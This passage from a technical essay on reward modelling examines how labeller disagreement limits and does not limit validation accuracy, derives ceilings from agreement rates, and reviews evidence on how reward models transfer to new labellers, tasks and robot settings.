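Inconsistency also seemed to affect the overall verdicts. Less consistent people gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable labels make the results more permissive. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and high ratings may partly be an artefact of the scale.

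It is also unclear how far results about ratings apply to comparisons. A person's idea of what deserves 50 points can drift without changing which of two answers they prefer. PRISM participants usually saw several models' answers together, so the score they gave a greeting might have depended on how good the other greetings were. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. Their argument is strongest when the outputs are close in quality or the question is about values.

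*Aligning to Illusions* reports an experiment in which fifty people chose one response from each pair they were shown and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice the switch in 91 percent of these cases. One had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet.

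This is good evidence that labellers' explanations are unreliable, but it doesn't show that their choices were arbitrary. The participants saw only one response when explaining, and they may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Some of their explanations described the response they had originally chosen. A direct test would be to have them make the same choice again, as the ten ChatGPT users did.

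### How much disagreement can careful procedure remove?

The improvement in OpenAI's summarisation labels between 2019 and 2020 is the best evidence that the way labels are collected affects their quality. The 2019 project needed labels quickly while the policy was still training, which made quality control difficult. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches. They gave labellers paid training, explained the researchers' own choices, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. They also had labellers write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

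When the researchers discussed comparisons before answering, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. That suggests much of their disagreement came from things one of them had overlooked or weighed differently, though they may also have deferred to one another.

Some of the improvement came from teaching labellers what the researchers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues say that they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, and that they kept labellers who agreed with them. A rule that short answers are better would settle the necklace question in the same way. Labellers would agree more, but their labels would be weaker evidence of what other people like.

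Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short tasks and clear instructions, but warn against trying to define subjective concepts exhaustively. They cite a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

More agreement among labellers doesn't always produce better training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others didn't make the reward model more accurate, and that leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse.

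## How high can validation accuracy go?

Disagreement among labellers limits validation accuracy, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which labellers agree with one another. Researchers often treat the two as the same number. *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) states that older preference datasets have accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70 percent because labellers disagree. By that estimate, a reward model that levels off at 65 percent may have nothing left to learn, but it could still gain ten points if the real ceiling is 75 percent.

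### Why a model can beat the agreement rate

Suppose 80 percent of labellers prefer output A to output B. Two randomly chosen labellers then agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a reward model that scores A higher agrees with a random labeller 80 percent of the time. The model does better because it always matches the majority, while a random labeller sides with the minority 20 percent of the time.

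*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this in simulations. Two simulated labellers sorted examples into two classes, with a probability that depended on a single number attached to each example. A simple classifier then learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new examples, the labellers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the classifier agreed with them at about 0.35.

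The two simulated labellers followed the same rule, so they could equally represent one person answering twice. A model can therefore also match a person's choices more often than that person repeats them.

The same thing happens with real data. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier review by Boguslav and Cohen, which found 20 systems in six papers that outperformed human agreement, on tasks from reading clinical notes to detecting deception.

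### From the agreement rate to the ceiling

The ceiling in what follows is the highest accuracy against single labels that any predictor could reach if it sees the prompt and both outputs but doesn't know who the labeller is. Let p be the share of labellers who prefer A on some pair. Then

chance that two labellers agree = p² + (1 − p)²

accuracy of the best predictor = max(p, 1 − p)

Both depend only on how far p is from one half. Call that distance d, which is 0 for an even split and ½ for a unanimous pair. The chance that two labellers agree is then ½ + 2d², and the best predictor's accuracy is ½ + d. Averaging over all pairs gives the agreement rate a and the ceiling c:

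a = ½ + 2 × average of d²

c = ½ + average of d

Since d is never more than ½, 2d² is never more than d, and so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate. For the upper limit, the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √((2a − 1)/4). Together these give

a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Agreement rate | Highest possible ceiling, single labels | Highest possible ceiling, majority of three labels |
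|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 65% | 77% | 87% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |

In both columns, the lowest possible ceiling is the agreement rate itself, so an agreement rate of 60 to 70 percent allows a ceiling anywhere from 60 to 82 percent. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data, one of the older datasets that Lambert and colleagues had in mind, labellers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, so even the lowest possible ceiling is above 70 percent.

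When the two options are equally popular and labellers agree with each other at a kappa of κ, the best predictor agrees with them at a kappa between κ and √κ. For Richie and colleagues' simulation, the range is 0.16 to 0.40, and their classifier's kappa of 0.35 falls inside it.

The same bounds have been known since the 1960s in another form. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, studied a classifier that gives each new case the label of the most similar case it has already seen. With unlimited data, the most similar case is practically identical to the new one, so its label works like a second labeller's opinion. The classifier's error rate is then the rate at which two labellers disagree, 1 − a. The lowest error rate any classifier could reach is 1 − c, and Cover and Hart's result is

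1 − c ≤ 1 − a ≤ 2c(1 − c)

Solving the right-hand inequality for c gives the upper limit above. Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the data, but Devroye (1981) proved the result without them in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a related bound for choices among more than two options. It limits how accurate the average labeller can be, measured against an ideal answer that nobody observes. With many labellers, the limit is √a, where a is the agreement rate, provided that one labeller being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If the ideal answer is the one most people prefer, the average labeller's accuracy equals c, so an agreement rate of 72.6 percent limits c to 85.2 percent. This is slightly looser than the 83.6 percent from the formula for two options.

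### When the bounds don't apply

The derivation assumes that the two labellers judge each pair independently and come from the same population as the people whose labels the model is tested on. The OpenAI researchers' 95 percent agreement would suggest a ceiling of 95 to 97 percent, but those labellers had discussed their judgements, so they weren't independent, and a reward model has no access to the discussion. Shared instructions don't cause this problem, because a model can learn their effects. For instance, if every labeller follows a rule that shorter answers are better, the rule changes p itself.

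Agreement between two different groups can also give the wrong ceiling. Bai and colleagues' figure of about 63 percent is for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers shared tastes that the researchers lacked, they would agree with one another more often than with the researchers, and the ceiling for predicting their labels could be above the 75.5 percent the formula gives.

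The agreement rate must also be measured on the same kind of pairs as the validation accuracy. When Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models, they used only validation labels that the labeller had given with high confidence. They set each labeller's confidence threshold so that these labels would agree with the researchers' labels about 80 percent of the time. An agreement rate measured on all pairs would underestimate how high accuracy can go on a validation set like this.

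### The same agreement rate can hide different ceilings

OpenAI's InstructGPT training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. By the formula, the ceiling is between 72.6 and 83.6 percent. Two imaginary datasets show the extremes:

| | Every pair splits 83.6 to 16.4 | 45.2% of pairs are unanimous, the rest are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers agree | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Ceiling against single labels | 83.6% | 72.6% |
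| Ceiling against the majority of three | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| Three labellers all agree | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Four labellers split two against two | 11% | 21% |

On every pair in the first dataset, most people prefer the same response, but any single label has a 16.4 percent chance of going the other way. Taking the majority of three labels removes many of these minority choices. In the second dataset, a majority vote doesn't help. Some pairs are unanimous, so there is nothing to correct, and on the others people are evenly split, so the majority of three labels is equally likely to favour either response.

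Real datasets are somewhere in between, and the effect of majority voting gives some idea of where. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single labeller. If the labellers and researchers all came from one population with 72 percent agreement, we would expect the majority choice to agree 78 percent of the time in the first kind of dataset and 72 percent in the second, so the observed 77 percent is close to what we would expect from the first kind.

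With an agreement rate of 72 percent alone, the ceiling could be anywhere from 72 to 83 percent. Adding the 77 percent figure narrows the range to between about 80 and 82.5 percent. The low end is sensitive to small errors in that figure, though. If the true figure were 76 percent, the low end would drop to about 78 percent.

Treating labellers and researchers as one population seems reasonable here, because labellers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. But the estimate applies only to pairs where nobody was indifferent, since Stiennon and colleagues excluded the rest.

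Despite the benefit of majority labels, they usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. This choice is consistent with their results, in which halving the number of comparisons lowered validation accuracy by about 1.1 points. Collecting three labels per comparison on the same budget would leave a third as many comparisons, which would reduce accuracy by about 1.7 points before counting any gain from cleaner labels.

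When a dataset has several labels per pair, training on the majority choice isn't clearly better than training on the share of votes for each output. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two using ordinary Bradley-Terry models with 3 billion parameters, tested on the human votes from Frick and colleagues' benchmark. With MultiPref as the training data, the models matched 59.3 percent of the votes when trained on vote shares and 57.1 percent when trained on majorities. For HelpSteer3, the figures were 60.9 and 60.3 percent. On RewardBench, where one answer is usually clearly better, majority labels did better for MultiPref (75.9 against 71.7 percent) and worse for HelpSteer3.

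### How many labels per pair does it take?

Adding a third label per pair makes the estimate of the agreement rate more precise, but it doesn't narrow the range of possible ceilings. The probability that two labellers agree is 1 − 2p(1 − p), and the probability that three all agree is p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both depend on p only through p(1 − p), so either one determines the other, which is why the two imaginary datasets have the same rate of three-way agreement.

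A fourth label does help, because in the table four labellers split evenly on 21 percent of pairs in the dataset with coin flips but on only 11 percent in the other. The comparison with researchers worked because the researcher's choice was in effect a fourth label. With dozens of labels per pair, one could estimate p for each pair directly and average the majority's share across all pairs.

With only a few labels, that direct method gives a ceiling that is too high. Suppose someone takes three labels per pair, finds the majority choice, and counts how many of the same three labels match it. Unanimous pairs count as 100 percent and two-to-one splits as 67 percent. For either dataset in the table, the result would be

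0.589 × 1 + 0.411 × 0.667 = 0.863

This is above 83.6 percent, the highest ceiling that the agreement rate allows. The error comes from using the same labels to determine the majority and to test it. Even if the population is evenly split on a pair, three labels will still produce a majority.

One can avoid this by choosing the majority from some labels and testing it on another. The result is, if anything, too low, because the majority in a small group is sometimes the minority in the population. On the first imaginary dataset, the majority of three labels predicts a fourth 78.8 percent of the time, almost five points below the ceiling. Using both methods at least shows how uncertain the answer is.

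Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much this can matter. The main dataset, GoEmotions, contains short texts that people labelled with the emotions expressed, with an average of 3.4 labellers per text. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven classes and estimated the lowest possible error rate in several ways:

| Method | Lowest possible error | Ceiling on accuracy |
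|---|---|---|
| Direct count, after removing estimated labelling mistakes | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Direct count | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| Correction for small samples (the NSB estimator) | 39.1% | 60.9% |

A standard public classifier had an error rate of 38.8 percent on this task. Its accuracy is almost 20 points below the ceiling estimated by the first method and slightly above the ceiling estimated by the last. Inoshita treats a result above the ceiling as a warning that something is wrong with the estimate, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance. The only conclusion that held under every method was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable.

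The problem should be less severe for preference pairs, because a few labels have only two options to cover, but it still exists, as the 86.3 percent above shows. More labels also help in Inoshita's results, where the gap between methods was about 5 points for a dataset with 8.5 labels per text and about 10 points for GoEmotions with the emotions grouped into four classes.

The limit also depends on whether labelling mistakes count towards it. A reward model can't predict random mistakes, so they lower the highest accuracy it can reach against the recorded labels, but they don't limit how well it can learn what people prefer. The first row of the table is closer to a limit that leaves mistakes out, although with so few labels it is hard to distinguish a mistake from an unusual opinion.

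### What if the model knows who the labeller is?

The ceiling so far assumes that the model makes the same prediction for every labeller. Suppose 70 percent of labellers always prefer the shorter of two answers and 30 percent always prefer the longer one. Two labellers chosen at random agree 58 percent of the time, and a model that always predicts the shorter answer is right 70 percent of the time. A model that knows which group each labeller belongs to could be right every time.

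The ceiling for such a model generally depends on how consistent each person is. The same formula applies if a is the rate at which people repeat their own choices. For the ten ChatGPT users who repeated 68 percent of their choices, it gives a very rough ceiling of 68 to 80 percent, assuming they didn't remember their first answers.

Fang and colleagues describe work that gives reward models information about the labeller, such as demographic attributes or group membership. This information could help a great deal if most disagreement between labellers comes from stable differences in taste, but it will hardly help if the disagreement comes from carelessness or near-ties.

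A model may also pick up clues about the labeller from the prompt. In PRISM, people judged answers to prompts they had written, and someone who writes terse prompts may also prefer terse answers. A second person judging the same pair would not share the first person's tastes, so agreement between the two would understate what a model could achieve. Inoshita makes a similar point about emotion labels, that a ceiling holds only for a particular set of inputs and group of labellers. A model that uses other information can exceed that ceiling without breaking any mathematical limit.

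### Is an observed plateau the ceiling?

When validation accuracy levels off during training, only further updates on the same data have been shown not to help. More comparisons or a larger model might still raise it. Testing this requires training several models of different sizes, or on different amounts of data, and comparing their best validation accuracies.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, another 5 points would take about 23 times as much data or a model about 7 times as large.

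They wrote that their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, was beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human. That accuracy is the lowest possible value for the ceiling. The estimate above suggests that the ceiling for these labels was several points higher, so the model probably had more room to improve than the comparison with one human implies.

Gains this small are easy to mistake for a plateau. Adding 20 percent more data should raise accuracy by only 0.3 points. Even the 1.1 points expected from doubling the data would be too small to detect reliably with a validation set of 1,000 pairs, where the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 2.8 points. Reducing that margin to 1.1 points would require about 6,500 independent pairs. Plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the amount of data also helps, because steady gains per doubling then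 form a straight line, whereas on an ordinary scale they look like a curve that is flattening out.

Touvron and colleagues reported a similar trend for Meta's Llama 2 reward models in 2023. Accuracy was still improving as weekly batches of new comparisons arrived, and larger models were more accurate with the same amount of data. They concluded that more labels would improve accuracy further, although Meta had already collected more than a million comparisons.

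Accuracy can't keep rising by a fixed amount per doubling, since it would eventually pass any ceiling. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) suggests how the gains may slow. The study used reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons in place of people. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the picks.

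The improvement in those scores grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This curve never levels off, but each doubling adds less than the one before. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would add about 72 percent as much as going from 600 to 1,200. For the smallest model, the formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation between dataset sizes, though a plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0 percent. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, from 2 at the smallest size to 1,000 at the largest, so the gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

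Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, drawing each one at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This reversed 33.6 percent of the labels, so a perfect reward model would match only 66.4 percent of them, in the middle of the range that Lambert and colleagues gave for older datasets. The chosen responses still improved with more data, along much the same curve as without the noise. When noise is random, then, collecting more comparisons can be worthwhile even if measured accuracy has a low ceiling. Human labels can also contain shared biases, which more data from the same people won't remove.

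### How accurate are reward models on human preferences now?

On unfiltered human choices, recent reward models tend to have an accuracy between the high fifties and the low seventies in percent. Fang and colleagues' small 3-billion-parameter models matched roughly 56 to 63 percent of the human votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark. The larger 70-billion-parameter Athene-RM-70B had already reached 66.6 percent on it in 2024. Verhoeven and colleagues' models peaked at 65 percent on PRISM and 72 percent on Community.

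The same model can score much higher when the labels are clearer. One of Fang and colleagues' models scored 83.8 percent on RewardBench and 61.4 percent on the human votes. Some of this difference must come from disagreement among voters, but it is hard to say how much. Each vote comes from one person judging answers to their own prompt, so there is no agreement rate to use in calculating a ceiling on accuracy.

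The best model in Lambert and colleagues' results averaged 75.3 percent on four older test sets. This is above the 60 to 70 percent ceiling they described but doesn't refute it, because a high score on an easier set could offset a score below 70 percent on a harder one. The average also gives a set of only 221 pairs the same weight as the 9,000 pairs of summaries.

The conventional scoring models in the top 20 scored between 71.4 and 75.3 percent on the older datasets, but between 50.7 and 76.8 percent on the benchmark's difficult chat questions. The narrow range on the older datasets could mean that the models are near a ceiling, or that they learned from similar data and share the same weaknesses.

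### Telling noise from too little data or capacity

Several tests can help show why a reward model has stopped improving:

| Test | If label noise is the limit | If the data is too limited | If the model is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on twice as many pairs | Little change | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| Train a larger pretrained model on the same pairs | Little change | Accuracy may rise | Accuracy rises |
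| Check pairs on which many labellers agree | Few errors | Many errors | Many errors |
| Train two models on separate halves of the data | They differ mainly where labellers split | They differ on many clear pairs | They make many of the same errors on clear pairs |

The first two tests need no new labels, because a developer can train on an eighth, a quarter and a half of the existing data and see whether accuracy is still rising. A flat result is harder to interpret than a rising one. In Inoshita's study, a larger network had an error rate of 38.6 percent, about the same as two smaller ones (38.2 and 38.8 percent). That could mean that all three had reached the ceiling, or that all three had learned the same mistakes from the training labels.

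The third test is the most direct. Two reward models can have the same accuracy on single labels but very different error rates on clear pairs. For example, both could have a validation accuracy of 72.6 percent, one on each of the imaginary datasets above. The model on the dataset of unanimous pairs and coin flips has reached the ceiling, so when ten labellers all agree on a pair, it will almost always agree with them. The model on the other dataset is 11 points below the ceiling and contradicts the majority on 16.4 percent of pairs, and it will still be wrong about 16 percent of the time when ten labellers agree.

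This test requires several labels for at least some of the validation pairs. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeller's comparisons from a shared pool that others also labelled. They used the pool to check quality, but its labels could also help estimate the ceiling on validation accuracy.

In another test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries, so the better version in each pair was known in advance. A separate group of people then compared the two versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did so only 62.6 percent of the time. Noise in human judgement can't explain that gap, since people did much better on the same comparisons. The model had learned to favour longer summaries, so it could still improve on these pairs whatever its overall accuracy.

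More data and a larger model won't always fix errors on clear pairs. In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues let the labellers use two pieces of information but gave the classifier only one. The classifier beat the labellers' agreement rate when the missing piece mattered little, but fell below that rate when it mattered a lot. A reward model could face the same problem if labellers checked facts online or followed written guidelines that the model never sees. Its accuracy would then level off below the ceiling for someone with that information, and anyone relying on the first two tests in the table would wrongly blame label noise.

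As another check, a developer can have an existing reward model label the same pairs, reverse some of the labels at random, and train a new model on them. The ceiling is then known exactly, as it was with Aouad and colleagues' 66.4 percent. If the new model falls well short of it, that much data is probably not enough to learn the human labels either, since human preferences are unlikely to be easier to learn than another network's scores. Reaching the ceiling would be weaker evidence that the data is sufficient, because human preferences may be harder to learn.

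Good calibration doesn't establish how high validation accuracy can go, because a well-calibrated model may still fail to identify the better output in pairs where nearly everyone would agree.

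## Does agreement carry over to new labellers and new tasks?

Agreement usually carries over to new labellers and new tasks, but rarely in full. OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models were about 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of labellers who weren't in their training data. The drop in accuracy on new tasks varies much more, from a point or two to most of a model's advantage over guessing.

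### What each split tests

A validation set only tests generalisation to what the developer kept out of training:

| Unit kept on one side of the split | What validation accuracy tests | What can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairs, at random | New comparisons | The same prompts, and often the same outputs |
| Whole prompts | New requests | Similar prompts from the same user |
| Whole users (the people who wrote the prompts) | Requests from new people | The same labellers |
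| Whole labellers | New judges | The same pairs, labelled by other people |
| Whole tasks | New kinds of work | The same labellers and guidelines |

Each split holds out only one thing, so a split by labeller can still test the model on pairs it saw in training. Suppose two people label every pair and agree on 70 percent of them. If the developer trains on one person's labels and tests on the other's labels for the same pairs, a model that has only memorised its training set will score 70 percent. The developer has to hold out the prompts as well, which happens automatically when each prompt has only one labeller.

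*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses a strict version of the task split. It trains a reward model on one preference domain and tests it on all the others, without using any examples from them for training or tuning.

"New task" has no standard definition. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses three shifts: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from an engineering forum to a cooking forum, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence. The cooking answers have the same format as the engineering ones and differ mainly in subject and style of argument, so good transfer between the two forums would be less impressive than good transfer from chat to robotics.

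A familiar task can also have unfamiliar outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reward model whose accuracy fell from 72.3 to 65.69 percent when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Some of that drop may not be the model's error, since random words can make the better response the worse of the two.

### When benchmark prompts are in the training data

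In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters on about 80,000 public preference pairs. The larger model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. The benchmark's maintainers then warned the team that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

A script that looks for shared runs of at least seven words matched 5,402 training prompts to 673 prompts in RewardBench. A language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had written most of the training prompts. The maintainers suspected that it had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and had reproduced them. Splitting a dataset by prompt can't prevent this kind of leak, because the overlap is with a test set that someone else built.

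Removing the overlapping pairs and retraining raised the scores slightly:

| Reward model | RewardBench score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| 27 billion parameters | 93.8 | 94.3 |

There is no sign that the overlap inflated the results. One likely reason is that only the prompts overlapped. The training pairs had their own responses, and another reward model chose between them, so they didn't contain the benchmark's answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that differ from RewardBench's. The score changes are also small enough to be noise, since a score of 94 percent on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs has a margin of error of almost 1 point.

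Overlap of this kind is common. The same script found 15,349 matching prompts in a popular collection of 700,000 preference pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) more cautiously excludes RewardBench and two other benchmarks that are older than the language models it starts from. This also guards against overlap with those models' training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

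### New labellers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of new labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been left out once. The models matched 72.4 percent (±0.4 points) of the choices of labellers in the training groups and 69.6 percent (±0.9 points) of the choices of labellers in the group left out.

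Agreement is 2.8 points lower with new labellers from the same pool. The amount of training data can't explain the gap, because both figures come from the same models. The gap probably arises because each model learns the average taste of the labellers it was trained on, which differs slightly from the left-out group's average. If the 72.4 percent includes any pairs used in training, memorisation explains some of the gap, and the effect of changing labellers is even smaller.

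The models could have improved more by learning the labellers' shared preferences than by learning individual tastes. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so the best possible accuracy in predicting a new labeller from the same pool should be at least that high. The models' accuracy was 69.6 percent, at least 3 points below that limit.

All five groups worked for OpenAI under the same instructions, so the experiment says little about labellers hired elsewhere or about the public. Tests on a different population usually change the prompts and outputs too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained one reward model on each of many public datasets and scored them all on the same benchmarks, including the human votes collected by Frick and colleagues:

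| Training data | RewardBench | Human votes from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Preference | 88.1% | 62.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0% | 64.4% |
| HelpSteer | 78.8% | 56.9% |
| 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes | 74.5% | 69.4% |

The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes was the best of these four at predicting votes from the same website and the worst on RewardBench. HelpSteer's labels also come from people, but the model trained on them did little better than chance on the votes. That 12.5-point difference is much larger than InstructGPT's 2.8 points, though it's impossible to tell how much of it is due to the labellers.

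### From Reddit posts to news articles

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues took reward models trained only on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles:

| Who was compared with the labellers on news summaries | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reward model with 1.3 billion parameters | 62.4% |
| Reward model with 6.7 billion parameters | 66.5% |
| Other labellers | 66.9% |

The larger model agreed with a labeller almost as often as another labeller did, without any training on news. Its size seems to have helped about as much on news as it would have on Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues measured a gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size on Reddit summaries. At that rate, going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters should add 4.3 points, and on news it added 4.1.

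The reward model may still have lost accuracy in the move from Reddit posts to news articles. An agreement rate of 66.9 percent between labellers is consistent with a ceiling on model accuracy anywhere from 66.9 to 79 percent, so a model trained on news comparisons might have done much better. The two tasks are also fairly similar, since a good summary of either a Reddit post or a news article is short, accurate and covers the main points.

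### Helpfulness and safety

Meta's Llama 2 project offers the missing comparison with a model trained for the target task. Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model mainly for helpfulness and another mainly for safety, then tested both on both kinds of comparison:

| Reward model | Helpfulness test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracies are best compared within a column, because the two test sets differ in difficulty and accuracy depends heavily on how strong the labellers' preferences were. On the safety test, the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points less accurate than the safety model. On the helpfulness test, the safety model was 7 points behind the helpfulness model and not far above chance.

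The asymmetry probably reflects the training data. The helpfulness model's training mix included a substantial share of safety data, while the safety model's mix included only about a tenth helpfulness data. The safety model's 56.2 percent is therefore the better guide to agreement on a task nearly absent from training, and it may still be too high for an entirely new one.

### How much comes from the underlying language model?

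A task can be missing from the preference data and still be familiar to the network. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons but started from different language models. Two of them were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one fresh from pretraining and one that Meta had already trained to follow instructions:

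| Starting model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% |
| Instruction-trained | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% |

The choice of starting model made little difference on ordinary chat but a 20-point difference on safety, even though the human comparisons were identical. The instruction-trained model presumably already distinguished safe replies from unsafe ones, so the reward model only had to learn that people prefer the safe ones. The HelpSteer2 labellers' comparisons therefore account for only part of the 84.6 percent.

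This may also help explain some surprisingly good transfer. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that reward models trained only on votes from the mathematics board of StackExchange, a question-and-answer website, predicted general human preferences about as well as models trained on the whole site. Mathematics answers can teach a network to favour clear, correct and complete answers, if it can already recognise them, even though they can't teach it much about what makes a good poem or a polite refusal. But they could equally teach it a shortcut that happens to work on many benchmarks, such as favouring longer answers.

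### Robot tasks: familiar tasks, new attempts

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports high accuracy on ten simulated household tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The model had learned from other attempts at the same ten tasks, so only the attempts in the test were new. The labels come from task success rather than human preferences. Each pair has one successful and one failed attempt, and the successful one counts as preferred.

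The preference-trained model in this experiment watches eight frames from each of two attempts, along with start and goal images, and picks the better attempt. The test set had 46 successes and 93 failures. Pairing every success with every failure at the same task gave 433 pairs:

| Task | Successes, failures | Pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval | Accuracy, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
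| 0 | 6, 8 | 48 | 100.0% | 100–100% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 4, 2 | 8 | 100.0% | 100–100% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 3, 8 | 24 | 100.0% | 100–100% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 5, 3 | 15 | 93.3% | 73.3–100% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 7, 12 | 84 | 97.6% | 89.3–100% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 2, 5 | 10 | 70.0% | 20.0–100% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 7, 10 | 70 | 92.9% | 78.6–100% | 92.9% |
| 7 | 5, 4 | 20 | 100.0% | 100–100% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 4, 31 | 124 | 96.0% | 87.9–100% | 94.4% |
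| 9 | 3, 10 | 30 | 100.0% | 100–100% | 100.0% |
| Average | | | 95.0% | 89.9–99.0% | 96.7% |

The number of attempts matters more here than the number of pairs. Task 5 has ten pairs but only two successes, so misjudging one success could make half its pairs wrong. Nie and colleagues allowed for this by resampling attempts rather than pairs, so the interval for task 5 is wide.

The intervals of 100 to 100 percent are an artefact of the method, because resampling a test with no errors never produces an error. For task 1, even if the eight pairs were independent, a model with a true accuracy of 69 percent would get all of them right about 5 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues also caution against reading these intervals as certainty.

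The order of the attempts also affected the model's choice. Across all the pairs, the model was right 92.6 percent of the time when the successful attempt came first and 99.3 percent when it came second. Reversing the order changed its choice on about 7 percent of pairs. A standard reward model can't have this problem because it scores each output separately. For a model that reads both outputs together, a developer can run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

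Nie and colleagues then used the model to guide reinforcement learning on tasks 1, 3, 7 and 9, where its preference accuracy averaged 98.3 percent. They measured the policy's success rate averaged over the whole of training, and at the last evaluation:

| What the reward model learned from | Average success during training | Success at last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of successful attempts only | 19.6% | 46.1% |
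| Timing, plus preferences between whole attempts | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Timing, plus marked setbacks and stalls within attempts | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Adding preferences barely changed the average success rate, while marking where progress stopped or reversed nearly doubled it. The results varied widely between the five training runs for each method, but the third method had the highest average on all four tasks.

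The 98.3 percent accuracy was for the part of the network that compared attempts, which the policy never used. Its rewards came from a separate part that estimated how far the robot had got at each moment, and they depended on changes in that estimate. Knowing that one attempt succeeded and another failed isn't enough to tell when the failed one went wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that accurate preference predictions make poor rewards.

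### Robot tasks that were absent from training

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, ran a test in which the tasks really were new. They trained reward models on four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO, the collection that Nie and colleagues also used, and tested them on attempts from a fifth group, LIBERO-90. They measured how well the scores ordered successful and failed attempts, using Kendall's tau:

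| Training | Tau on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Progress in successful attempts | 0.63 |
| The same, plus preferences | 0.74 |
| The same, plus preferences and failed attempts | 0.92 |
| Preferences and failed attempts, but a network without the pretrained vision-language model | −0.14 |

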